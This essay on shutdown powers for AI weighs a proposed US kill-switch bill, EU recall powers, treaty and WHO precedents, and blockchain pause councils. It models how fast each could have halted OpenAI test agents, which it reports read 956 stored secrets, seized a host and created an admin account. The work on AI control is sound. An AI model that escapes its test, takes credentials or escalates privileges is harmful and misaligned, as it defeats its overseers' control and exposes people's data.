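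The type of model is another obstacle. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the model mainly responsible for the attack was unreleased. To be covered, a model must also have used more than $100 million of computing power in training, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exclude any new model in the year of its release, because it earned nothing the year before. The homeland security secretary would update these definitions every year and could close that gap.

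Even a bill without these limits would have come too late for Hugging Face, which ended the breach itself on 13 July. OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and a government that relies on the company for information can't act before the company knows. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. An order might have helped between 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, and 29 July, when it found and shut down the last version of the model. Officials could then have required a complete halt and checked that it had happened.

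The Act would probably not have authorised the June shutdown either, because tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards does not count as any of the four kinds of incident unless serious damage follows. The Act does not change export law, so the government could still use export controls as it did in June.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters make separate cases for requiring companies to keep a working off switch and for letting the government use it. The first is easier to defend. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI noted that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. OpenAI needed ten days to finish stopping one family of models, which suggests that this is a real problem. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though this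 is weak evidence of whether voters want a cabinet secretary to control it.

The case for the government's power rests on companies' conflicts of interest and the need for what Lieu calls "clear authority and process". In its June statement, Anthropic also supported a legal power to block unsafe deployments, if the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that AI will soon be able to run cyberattacks at machine speed. This is a good reason to build an off switch, but an order that passes through four officials would arrive well after such an attack had begun.

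Under the bill, the secretary must find that an incident has occurred, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress, so Charles (2026) overstates the danger in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". But the fourth kind of incident is very broad. Models often pursue unintended goals, usually harmlessly, and a hostile secretary could probably find an example at any large company. Narrowing the definition, or requiring one of the two consulted officials to agree, would answer most of this objection.

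TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a different worry, continuity for businesses that depend on a model the government might switch off. The bill tells the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure only when writing the rules for companies, and a company that depends on one model would still need a substitute ready. Governments abroad share this worry. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes growing unease about Washington's control over models used around the world. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported on 1 July that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

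In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Popovski, an adviser to the Governance Institute of Australia, objects that a "big red button" draws attention away from prevention. Popovski wants organisations to give each agent only the access it needs and to name a person responsible for it. Tighter limits on access would have done more than the bill to prevent the July breach. But governments could have a shutdown power as well, and Popovski accepts a kill switch as a last resort.

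By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed in the last weeks of the Congress. If it doesn't pass by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Union already has such a law. Article 93 of its 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Unlike the American bill, Article 93 does not require an incident to have happened first.

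A case would normally go through several stages. It might begin with a company's own report, a complaint from a business that builds on the model, or a formal alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents and, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states, test the model itself. It may also hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Otherwise it can request a restriction or a recall. A company that ignores the request could face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

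The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before any such measure, and testing a model and negotiating over the results would probably take months. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. Article 93 also seems to allow a recall without a prior evaluation, because it requires an evaluation only for orders to reduce a systemic risk. An urgent recall could therefore take days, but nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has rehearsed one. The Next Web notes that the AI Office publishes nothing about its use of these powers.

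Voting would account for very little of the delay, most of which would come from gathering evidence and giving the company a hearing. The Commission decides by a majority of its members, so if all 27 commissioners took part, 14 would have to agree. If each takes two hours on average to vote, collecting 14 of 27 votes takes 1 hour 25 minutes, less than collecting nine of 12. The company has about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

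European officials might hear of an incident sooner than American ones. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five-day deadline had run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report to the Commission by 25 July, four days before it finished shutting the models down.

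It is unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI maintains that the main model in the attack was internal. The American bill has nearly the same gap. Both laws concern products, but the 2026 breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all came from tests. The Commission's power also ends at the EU's borders, so a recall could take a model away from European customers while its developer kept running it in California.

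### International proposals

Only an international agreement could stop a system everywhere, and few proposals explain how member countries would decide to do so. The best-developed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group which argues that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, well below what companies used for their leading models in 2024, and would track AI chips to check compliance.

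This approach mostly avoids the delay of voting, because the halt is already the rule and nobody has to agree to stop a particular training run. Detection could still be slow, because inspectors would have to notice that someone was training a forbidden model. The ban also does much less about an existing model that starts to misbehave, because stopping it would require a decision at the time. Whatever voting rule the coalition adopted, the United States or China could in practice end the halt by leaving.

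*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when audits find unacceptable risks. The effect of this power depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose the network had ten members, each with an independent 80 percent chance of recognising that a model was dangerous. The network would pause development 97 percent of the time if six votes were enough, but only 11 percent of the time if the vote had to be unanimous. Governments tend to want unanimity, or at least their own veto, before they let an outside body shut down a national industry.

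The United Nations Security Council illustrates the difficulty, since a substantive decision there needs nine of 15 votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If each permanent member had an independent 90 percent chance of letting a shutdown go ahead, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41 percent. The real odds would be worse for the systems that matter most, because the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, are permanent members and would be voting on their own firms' systems.

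The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the same problem by requiring a vote to block an inspection rather than to approve one. When one member government demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Blocking it takes 31 votes, so no single government has a veto. Governments might accept a similar rule for a short pause in AI training, though a pause would burden the country concerned far more than an inspection does. As of 2025, no government had requested one of these inspections, so there is no evidence of how the rule works in a real dispute.

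### A committee that needed another week

International bodies often ask experts for advice in an emergency, as the World Health Organization (WHO) did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its emergency committee met on 22 January 2020 to consider whether the outbreak in China was a "public health emergency of international concern", then WHO's highest alert. The committee split almost evenly. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked its members to meet again the next day, but they were still divided, and he declared no emergency. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, which Tedros made that day.

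In that week, confirmed cases in WHO's daily reports rose from 581 to 7,818. Some of the rise came from better testing, so the disease spread more slowly than the case count rose. It's also hard to say what harm the delay did, because a declaration doesn't oblige any country to act. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode in 2021, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. But it also called February a lost month, since many governments did little even after the declaration.

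Under WHO's rules the director-general makes the final decision, so the committee could not have stopped Tedros from declaring an emergency on the first day. But a leader whose advisers are divided may wait for them to agree, and then consultation works much like a vote. The homeland security secretary could easily end up in the same position if the director of national intelligence doubted that an incident was serious. Leaders can also overrule their advisers. In July 2022 Tedros declared mpox an emergency two days after WHO's committee met, although nine members had opposed a declaration and only six had favoured one.

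Part of the disagreement in 2020 was that several members thought it too early for a declaration because of its "restrictive and binary nature". The committee suggested that WHO create an intermediate level of alert. Intermediate options should make agreement easier for AI too, since officials who would hesitate to shut down a model might quickly agree to slow it or disable its internet access.

### How the powers compare

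| Power | Who decides | How many must agree | Trigger | Likely time | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, June 2026 | Commerce Department | No vote | National security concern | About seven hours from order to shutdown | Talks; lifted after 18 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland security secretary | 1, after consulting 2 others | An incident that has occurred outside testing | Hours once officials know, but companies have 15 days to report | Secretary within a week; appeals court |
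| EU AI Act | European Commission | 14 of 27 if all commissioners vote | "Necessary and appropriate" | Months; perhaps days if urgent | EU courts |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Coalition led by the US and China | No vote for runs over the limit | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned in advance; detection may be slow | – |
| A body using the Security Council's rule | 15 governments | 9, with no veto | A threat to peace | Hours if the permanent members agree; never if one refuses | None built in |
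| WHO declaration, January 2020 | Director-general | 1, after advice from a committee | International health emergency | Eight days from the first meeting | Committee meets again within three months |

The number of people who must agree explains little of the difference in speed. One person had the final say at WHO and took eight days, while 14 commissioners could in theory vote within an hour and a half. Vetoes are the exception because they can prevent a halt altogether. Where no one has a veto, earlier reports from companies would probably save more time than requiring fewer people to agree. Cutting the American reporting deadline from 15 days to one would save up to two weeks, while dropping the duty to consult would save a few hours.

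## Which rules let a group act fast and stay accountable?

Under the American bill, one official could order a shutdown alone, and it would last until that official or a court ended it. In several DeFi groups, a few people can stop a system for a limited time, but anything longer or more drastic needs the agreement of more people. These groups differ mainly in how they prevent those few people from misusing their power.

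### The Roman dictatorship

This way of dividing power is much older than blockchains. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, treat the dictatorship of the Roman Republic as the classic model of emergency power. In a crisis, the Senate could call on the consuls, the republic's chief magistrates, to name a dictator, who could set aside ordinary legal protections. The dictator served for at most six months and had no authority to change the constitution. Those who judged that there was an emergency did not receive the power themselves. Elem and Talmon also cite Rome as their example of a power meant to remove a threat and restore the normal rules as soon as possible.

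Rome chose its dictator after the emergency had begun, which would be far too slow to stop a theft that lasts 12 minutes. Today's emergency groups hold their powers in advance, so it makes sense to give them much less power than a dictator had. Rome also relied on custom to end a dictator's term. Sulla took the dictatorship without a time limit in 82 BC, Caesar took it for life in 44 BC, and no institution was strong enough to remove either. On a blockchain, software can end a power on a fixed date whether or not its holder agrees. An AI company would have to build a control that did the same.

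### Few to stop, many to restart

Scroll, a network built on Ethereum, gave the 12 members of its Security Council two multisigs. One needed nine signatures and could replace the network's software. The other needed three and could only pause the network, according to L2BEAT, which held one of the 12 seats. By the waiting-time formula, three signatures should arrive about two hours sooner than nine, so Scroll could pause that much faster without giving any three members the power to steal.

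The danger then is that a minority can block the restart. If restarting takes nine signatures, a faction of four could stop the network and keep it stopped. Lomax's *[Upgrade Proposal (Concept Only)] Beskar Council*, a design for a privacy network called Aztec, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Six of eight council members could have paused the network, but restarting it would have taken a software upgrade backed by 75 percent of the staked tokens, which holders lock up to help run the network. An Aztec developer objected that anyone with a quarter of the stake could then blackmail everyone else by refusing to restart. Lomax agreed that the risk was real but defended it as a tradeoff for making a malicious upgrade harder.

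A pause that ends by itself takes away most of this leverage. ZKsync's soft freeze ends after 12 hours and its hard freeze after seven days. The network has since cut its council from 12 members to eight, and under ZKsync's *Schedule 3*, three members can now order a soft freeze and six can order a hard one. Once the council has used both, it can't order another freeze until it has passed an emergency upgrade together with the guardians and the foundation. ZKsync expects members to respond within six hours, which would leave them at least half of the soft freeze to decide on a hard one.

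Removing members who never answer can also make a council easier to assemble. Lewellen recommends doing this while keeping the percentage threshold the same. With a 75% threshold, a council of 12 needs nine signatures, which it can't collect if four members have disappeared. Removing those four lowers the requirement to six signatures from the remaining eight members.

Scroll's arrangement failed in a way no threshold could have prevented. Scroll's *Governance Update* (2026) proposed dissolving the council because it cost too much for how little the network used it, and moving its powers to a multisig that Scroll would run. Delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, asked who the new signers were, how many signatures they needed and why there was no binding vote. The council no longer exists. L2BEAT argues that a change like this should have gone to a vote and taken at least 30 days.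 As a former council member, L2BEAT had something to lose, but its point is fair, because a council can do little to check an operator that can abolish it.

While it existed, the council had also failed to notice that users were overpaying heavily. Over six days, Scroll's team had raised two settings that determined users' fees. The council's members had a formal duty to protect users from this kind of harm, but nobody had given them the tools to detect it.

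### A deputy who can only pause

Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, lets a deputy pause it alone. L2BEAT reports that the Optimism Foundation is the deputy. Without a deputy, ten of the 13 members of Optimism's Security Council would have to sign. *DeputyPauseModule*, an Optimism specification still marked as proposed, requires that the deputy be able to carry out a pause within 30 minutes of its approval.

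The deputy's only power is to order a pause. Under Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, the council can dismiss the deputy at any time, and only the council can lift a pause before it lapses after three months. Someone could extend this to six months by pausing one network and then, just before that pause ended, pausing every network that shares its controls. After a pause lapses, nobody can order another until the council resets the mechanism, which a council that had stopped functioning could not do.

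Three months is a long time to leave a mistaken pause in place. If each council member takes two hours on average to sign, collecting ten of 13 signatures takes 2 hours 42 minutes on average, so the council could normally reverse the pause the same day. But if each member has an 80 percent chance of being reachable, the council would reach ten only 75 percent of the time, and users would have to wait while it kept trying.

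The deputy signs with a single key, which someone could steal. Optimism's engineers decided that the key must keep working even if it is stolen, because a safeguard that locked out a thief might also lock out the deputy in an emergency. To limit the damage, they made the key work only for pausing and made the deputy easy to replace. This is a reasonable choice when halting unnecessarily does much less harm than failing to halt when necessary.

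The specification also assumes that everyone involved knows which situations call for a pause. OpenAI's staff were not clear about this on 27 June. A deputy who can stop a system in minutes needs written criteria and practice in applying them. Optimism rehearses at least the mechanics of a pause. According to its *Superchain withdrawal pause test* (2025), its security team completed a drill on a test network on 14 April 2025 and scheduled one on the live network for a month later.

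Liqwid, a lending service, combines a deputy with a small group. In March 2024 it gave its core team a kill switch to use when the price data Liqwid depends on goes wrong. The switch needs one signature and takes five to 15 minutes. Elem and Talmon note that a separate multisig needing four signatures can also order a pause. Somebody else can therefore still stop the system if the core team is asleep or unwilling to act.

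### Expiry dates and renewal

According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker* documentation, an emergency committee that pauses a program loses its authority over that program until token holders vote to restore it. The pause currently lasts 21 days, and the committee can't lift it or choose its length. A dishonest committee could therefore stop each program in its charge for three weeks, but couldn't pause it again unless token holders restored its authority.

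Lido's *CircuitBreaker* proposal explains why the pause lasts 21 days. A vote takes five days, a second vote takes another five if the first misses its quorum, and the timelock adds at least four. The remaining week is for working out what went wrong and preparing the vote. If the pause were shorter than this process, the system would restart before anyone had decided what to do. This suggests that the quickest way to shorten pauses is to speed up the votes held during them.

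Each committee also has to send a signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it still controls its keys. If it misses the deadline, it loses its powers and only the DAO can restore them. The idea is good, but the deadline is a year, so if a committee lost its keys the day after a heartbeat, the loss could go unnoticed for almost 12 months. Requiring a signal every month, at an unannounced time, would be more useful and would also measure how fast members respond.

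Before 2026, Lido used a disposable version of this panic button. Each one could trigger a single halt of up to 14 days and expired within a year. Lido's *GateSeal* documentation describes the expiry as an "inconvenience bomb" that would push the DAO to find something better. Nobody triggered one in three years, so the committees caused no false halts, but there is also no record of how well the buttons worked in an emergency. Lido then proposed a version that never expires, to avoid the annual votes.

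Another of Lido's emergency powers lets four of seven people declare an emergency and five of another seven bypass part of the voting system. It was designed to be temporary and was due to end in June 2026, but Lido's *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed renewing it with the same thresholds.

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposes a rule to stop emergency powers from outlasting the emergency. A president could act alone only until the legislature can meet. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for a couple of months, and each later renewal would need more support, rising from 60 percent to 70 and then to 80. A government should still be able to win those votes if the emergency really threatened everyone, but it would find it harder and harder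 to keep its new powers merely because it liked them.

In a 12-member group that has paused an AI system, the rule would require seven votes for the first extension, then eight, nine and ten for the next three. Three members could therefore end the pause by blocking the fourth extension, the same number needed to start it if the group lets three members order a pause.

Whether that is desirable depends on which state is more dangerous. Ackerman assumed that emergency powers threaten liberty and that ending them is usually safe. A paused AI system is different, because ending the pause restarts the thing that caused the alarm. The rising thresholds would make more sense for pauses that nobody has justified with evidence. If an investigation confirms the danger, the system should stay off until somebody fixes it. Lido has a similar rule. Under *LIP-28*, the people who can start a pause need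 five of six signatures to make an existing one indefinite, and they can do so only during a wider dispute among token holders.

The naming service ENS shows what a higher threshold for renewal can do. Its Security Council, which can only cancel malicious proposals, was due to lose its powers on 24 July 2026. According to avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, the danger that led the DAO to create the council was as great as before. But ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026) records that the renewal was defeated by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports that the chief executive of ENS Labs, which develops the service, controlled about 3.26 million of those votes.

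Without that one holder, about 66 percent of the votes would have supported renewal, which is enough for a simple majority or Ackerman's 60 percent threshold, but not for a 70 percent threshold. Because the council's only power is to block, a rule meant to restrain emergency powers would have removed a safeguard against theft in this case. In the end, ENS (2026) announced a council with new members on 20 July, four days before the old council's powers were due to lapse.

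### Separate tracks for ordinary and urgent decisions

Taiko, another Ethereum-based network, handles urgent decisions separately from ordinary ones. Under the ordinary process in Taiko's *Proposal guidelines*, once five of the nine council members approve a proposal, it can take effect 21 days later unless holders of at least 10 percent of the tokens object. The process also includes a seven-day timelock. Proposals don't need token holders' votes to pass, so apathy can't block a harmless repair, but it can let a harmful proposal through.

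An urgent proposal from Taiko's council takes effect without a waiting period or veto, and the council keeps its contents encrypted so that an attacker can't read about a flaw before it is repaired. The guidelines say this takes six signatures, while L2BEAT says seven, but both figures are higher than the five needed for an ordinary proposal. Scroll required fewer signatures in an emergency because the signers could only pause the network. Taiko requires more because its council can use the urgent track to replace software, and token holders can't stop it.

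If each member takes two hours on average to sign, collecting seven of nine signatures takes about 2 hours 40 minutes. That is too slow for a first response but much faster than four weeks, so the track is best for a repair that follows a pause.

The weak point is that holders learn what was in an urgent proposal only after it has taken effect or expired, so they can't challenge the urgent label before then. L2BEAT adds that even the members have difficulty checking encrypted proposals with the tools Taiko provides, and that some members work for Taiko. Beanstalk lost about $77 million through an emergency route that accepted any proposal. A published list of what each track may be used for would help, especially if the software enforced it.

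If ordinary decisions are too slow, people will be tempted to use the urgent track for convenience. Taiko's *[PROPOSAL] Increasing Governance Agility* would cut the veto period from 21 days to 10 and the whole cycle from 28 days to 17. Making the ordinary track faster may prevent false emergencies better than making the urgent track harder to use.

### Freeze first, vote later

The response to the Cetus theft in May 2025 had three stages, each with its own decision-makers. ITC.ua's *Cetus Protocol attack* gives the times. The attack began at 10:30 UTC on 22 May, and monitoring systems detected it at 10:40. Cetus had shut its main pools by 10:58, about 18 minutes later. At 12:50 the validators of the Sui network, on which Cetus ran, began voting to refuse transactions from the attacker's addresses. By then about $61 million of the $223 million stolen could no longer be frozen, but the validators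 froze the rest.

Five days after the theft, the validators began a second vote on whether to take the frozen money back. Under the terms in Sui Foundation's *Cetus incident response onchain community vote*, voting could last a week but could end after two days if the remaining votes could no longer overturn a "yes". More than half of all stake had to take part, and holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another one. The foundation left its own stake out of the count. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended on 29 May.

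The proposal let one address act in the attacker's place for only two transactions, which the foundation would specify in advance. The money then went to a multisig wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec each held two keys, so no one organisation could move the money alone. Arbitrum's council briefly gave itself a broader power when it froze the Kelp attacker's ether, and the public learned about it afterwards.

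The Sui validators' freeze of the money stolen from Cetus users, followed by a vote on returning it, is probably the best example of a group acting quickly and answering for it later. But the vote tested less than the result suggests. It covered only whether to return the money to its owners, not whether the validators should have frozen it. A "no" would have left the network's rules unchanged and, presumably, the money frozen. Few people will vote against returning stolen savings, even if they dislike the freeze that made it possible. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares the outcome to the 2016 reversal of the theft from The DAO, which split the Ethereum community.

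The method also works only if the thing people are voting on stays in place during the vote. Money stays in place once validators refuse to move it. So does an AI model that has stopped running, so a company could pause a model first and let directors decide later whether to restart it. But a vote can't recover credentials or source code that agents have already copied to another machine.

### Giving up a power after using it

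StakeWise's emergency multisig recovered $20.7 million after the Balancer theft by using a power that many users did not know about. The seven signers gave the DAO's account temporary control over two tokens. According to DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds*, the account then destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet, created the same number for itself and gave up control. Anyone who held those tokens could see that the same seven people could have taken theirs in the same way.

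StakeWise responded by proposing to remove the power permanently. StakeWise's *[SWIP-37] Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* would keep the emergency multisig only to block malicious proposals. According to DefiLlama, the vote closed on 12 December 2025, less than six weeks after the theft, with every vote in favour.

Giving up the power removed a target for attackers and made the team's promise of a single use believable. But it also meant the DAO could no longer change how its main token worked. The team suggested waiting to give up the same power over the second token, because a planned feature still needed it. If another thief takes StakeWise's tokens, nobody will be able to do what the signers did in November.

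An AI company should not copy this for the power to stop a system, because it will almost certainly need that power again. But copying it could be useful for other powers that staff gain during an emergency, such as access to customers' private data. Those powers should end with the incident, and someone who did not hold them should check that they have ended.

### Stopping by default, narrowly or automatically

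OpenAI's rule is that staff pause a system if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, so the system stops if they hesitate. Under an ordinary voting threshold, members who are asleep, unsure or afraid of blame are in effect voting to continue. The rule protects best against the reluctance described in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* The essay argues that there will always be a reason to wait for one more analysis, because a shutdown has obvious victims among customers and employees while the disaster it prevents remains hypothetical. The rule fails if no alert arrives, or if a tired responder can close an alert without having to show why.

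Any of these rules is easier to accept when the stop is narrow. In December 2025, the token system on the Flow network produced counterfeit tokens, and an attacker took about $3.9 million before validators halted the whole network. Elem and Talmon report that Flow then restricted only 1,060 addresses, fewer than one in 10,000 accounts, and let everyone else continue using the network. The total stop came first because nobody knew at the start which accounts were involved. Starting narrow is better only when responders know how far the problem extends; at OpenAI, for example, stopping one model would not have been enough.

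A stop that looks narrow may also halt everything. At Relay, a service that moves money between blockchains, any one council member can suspend a program's permission to approve withdrawals. If no other program has that permission, the suspension halts new withdrawals for everybody. An AI company could similarly stop more than it intended by disabling a tool that all its products rely on, so it should find out beforehand what depends on each switch.

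Automatic triggers act without waiting for people. Euler, the lender robbed in 2023, now uses a condition in the Credible Layer to stop any single transaction from turning a healthy loan into one that its lender may seize. But a Lido contributor pointed out in the discussion of CircuitBreaker that outside events can cause a failure without breaking any written condition. Lido kept its brake manual, with no automatic detection.

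| Design | Example | Guards mainly against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold to stop, high to restart | Scroll: 3 and 9 of 12 | Slow response by honest members | A minority refuses to restart |
| Deputy who can only pause | Optimism Foundation | Waiting for signatures | The deputy hesitates or loses the key |
| Single use and expiry | Lido: once, for 21 days | Repeated or endless pauses | The danger outlasts the pause |
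| Separate tracks | Taiko: 5 of 9 with a veto, 6 or 7 without | Hidden changes in ordinary votes | Members label a routine change urgent |
| Freeze first, vote later | Sui, 2025 | Hasty permanent decisions | The harm can't be frozen |
| Giving up powers after use | StakeWise, 2025 | Emergency powers becoming normal | The same emergency happens again |
| Default to stop | OpenAI: 30 minutes | Hesitation | Nobody gets an alert, or staff dismiss it too easily |
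| Narrow stop first | Flow's restricted addresses | Harm to bystanders | Responders misjudge how far the problem extends |
| Automatic trigger | Credible Layer | Failures too fast for people | Nobody foresaw the failure |

### The rules applied to 19 July 2026

OpenAI's second alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July 2026, and by 14:43 its agents had read 956 stored secrets. Suppose each rule had been in force that day, every member recognised the danger at once and took two hours on average to respond, and engineers could stop the agents immediately. These assumptions are illustrative, and instant recognition is a very generous one, since recognising the danger took most of the time in the real incidents.

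| Rule | Average time of the stop | Chance of stopping by 14:43 if all are reachable | Same chance if each is reachable with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 12 | 12:13 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 12 | 12:36 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| One deputy without a backup | 14:03 | 74% | 59% |
| 9 of 12 | 14:35 | 61% | 20% |
| A council that needs 24 hours | 12:03 the next day | None | None |

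On average, the nine-vote group acts at 14:35, eight minutes before 14:43, but it would be too late about four times in ten, and four times in five if some members might be unreachable. The agents must also have begun reading the secrets before 14:43, so a stop at 14:35 might have protected only some of the secrets. A council as slow as Arbitrum's would have acted more than 18 hours after OpenAI's own staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

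The deputy does worse than the group of three because the decision depends on one person, who takes as long to respond as anybody else. Someone on duty who answered within ten minutes would be faster than either group, so the role needs a rota and at least one substitute. Two hours may also be optimistic for anyone off duty in San Francisco, where it was early on a Sunday morning.

The fast rule also leaves more time to work out what is happening. The group of three could have spent 2 hours 7 minutes on this and still, on average, have acted by 14:43. The group of nine had only those eight minutes. If it had taken two hours to recognize what was happening, it would have acted at 16:35, after an agent had taken complete control of a host machine but 13 minutes before one created its own administrator account. Under OpenAI's default-to-stop rule, even staff who still didn't understand the alert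 would have had to pause the test by 12:33.

None of these waiting times would have helped on 27 June, when the responders thought the test could continue. A group that required three votes would have needed three people who disagreed.

### Objections to fast stops

People stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. Suppose repeated false alarms reduce each member's chance of recognising a real emergency from 0.8 to 0.2. A group that needs three of 12 votes would then act in 44 percent of emergencies, and one that needs nine would act in fewer than one in 10,000. A low threshold therefore works much better when members are tired of false alarms. Default-to-stop rules are more vulnerable to this fatigue, because staff who expect every alarm to be false may get into the habit of dismissing them. Requiring staff to write down a reason for each dismissal, and having someone else read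 it the next day, would discourage this. Narrow stops help too, since staff will be more willing to pause one test than the whole company's research.

A member can also misuse the power to pause. *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?* includes one contributor's suggestion to let any member pause but require two to resume, so that two colleagues could undo a rogue member's pause. But the rogue could then pause again. Relay's rules seem open to this, because one member can suspend a program as soon as others have restored it. Lido's single-use rule and Optimism's power to dismiss the deputy both prevent it. With AI, a competitor might set off false alarms from outside, and removing a member wouldn't stop that. The better protection is to let monitors raise an alarm but keep the automatic response small and short, such as cutting internet access for half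 an hour.

Stopping a system harms the services that depend on it, even when there is good reason to stop it. Second Thoughts compares shutting down an AI built into the world economy to switching off the internet. Expiry dates limit this harm, but three weeks is already a long time for Lido's users to go without withdrawals, and a hospital could not go that long without its software. The most useful design here is the narrow stop, with an older version of the model ready to take over. Second Thoughts would go further by keeping advanced AI out of critical systems altogether, because someone might have to shut it down. Few companies are likely to accept that, but a hospital could reasonably insist on a tested substitute before relying on one model.

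Low thresholds don't prevent accidental restarts, which are a smaller risk. Microsoft took its Tay chatbot offline 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, then accidentally put it back online about a week later during a test. A high threshold for restarting would have prevented this only if the software had enforced it.

By the time a wider group votes, the people who acted have usually changed the situation, and disagreeing with them may be awkward or expensive. A large majority afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the emergency was real. Scroll's *[RFC] Emergency Quorum Adjustment*, for example, told delegates that the council could lower the quorum without a vote, and asked them to endorse "this decision". Solend's token holders approved emergency powers one day and voted 1,480,264 to 3,535 the next day to cancel them, according to Fortune's *Solana DeFi platform Solend votes to reverse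 emergency powers* (2022).

The best answer to this pressure is to make the stop expire unless the people who ordered it win a vote to continue it. Ackerman's rising thresholds make that vote harder to win each time. It also helps to ask separately whether the stop was justified and what should happen next. With separate questions, Sui's validators could have condemned the freeze and still returned the money. For an AI system, someone who did not order the pause should report on whether the alarm was real before anyone votes on a restart.

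Some failures, such as Knight Capital's or a theft in a single transaction, happen too fast for any person to respond. Only automatic triggers can limit them, and only if somebody has described the danger in advance. Slower attacks leave time for a person to act. L2BEAT recommends that the network's operator act first, by pausing the network or blocking the attacker's transactions. Delays on transactions that bypass the operator would then give the council time to assess the situation.

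A limit on speed can give people time to respond even when nobody has foreseen the failure. Lido's *Deposit Security Module* gives the example of allowing at most 150 deposits at a time, with 25 blocks (about five minutes) between batches. One honest guardian can then halt deposits before the damage spreads, even if most of the others are colluding. OpenAI could have similarly limited how many stored secrets its agents could read. At 100 an hour, the agents could have read at most about 270 of the 956 by 14:43, even if nobody had recognised the danger by then.
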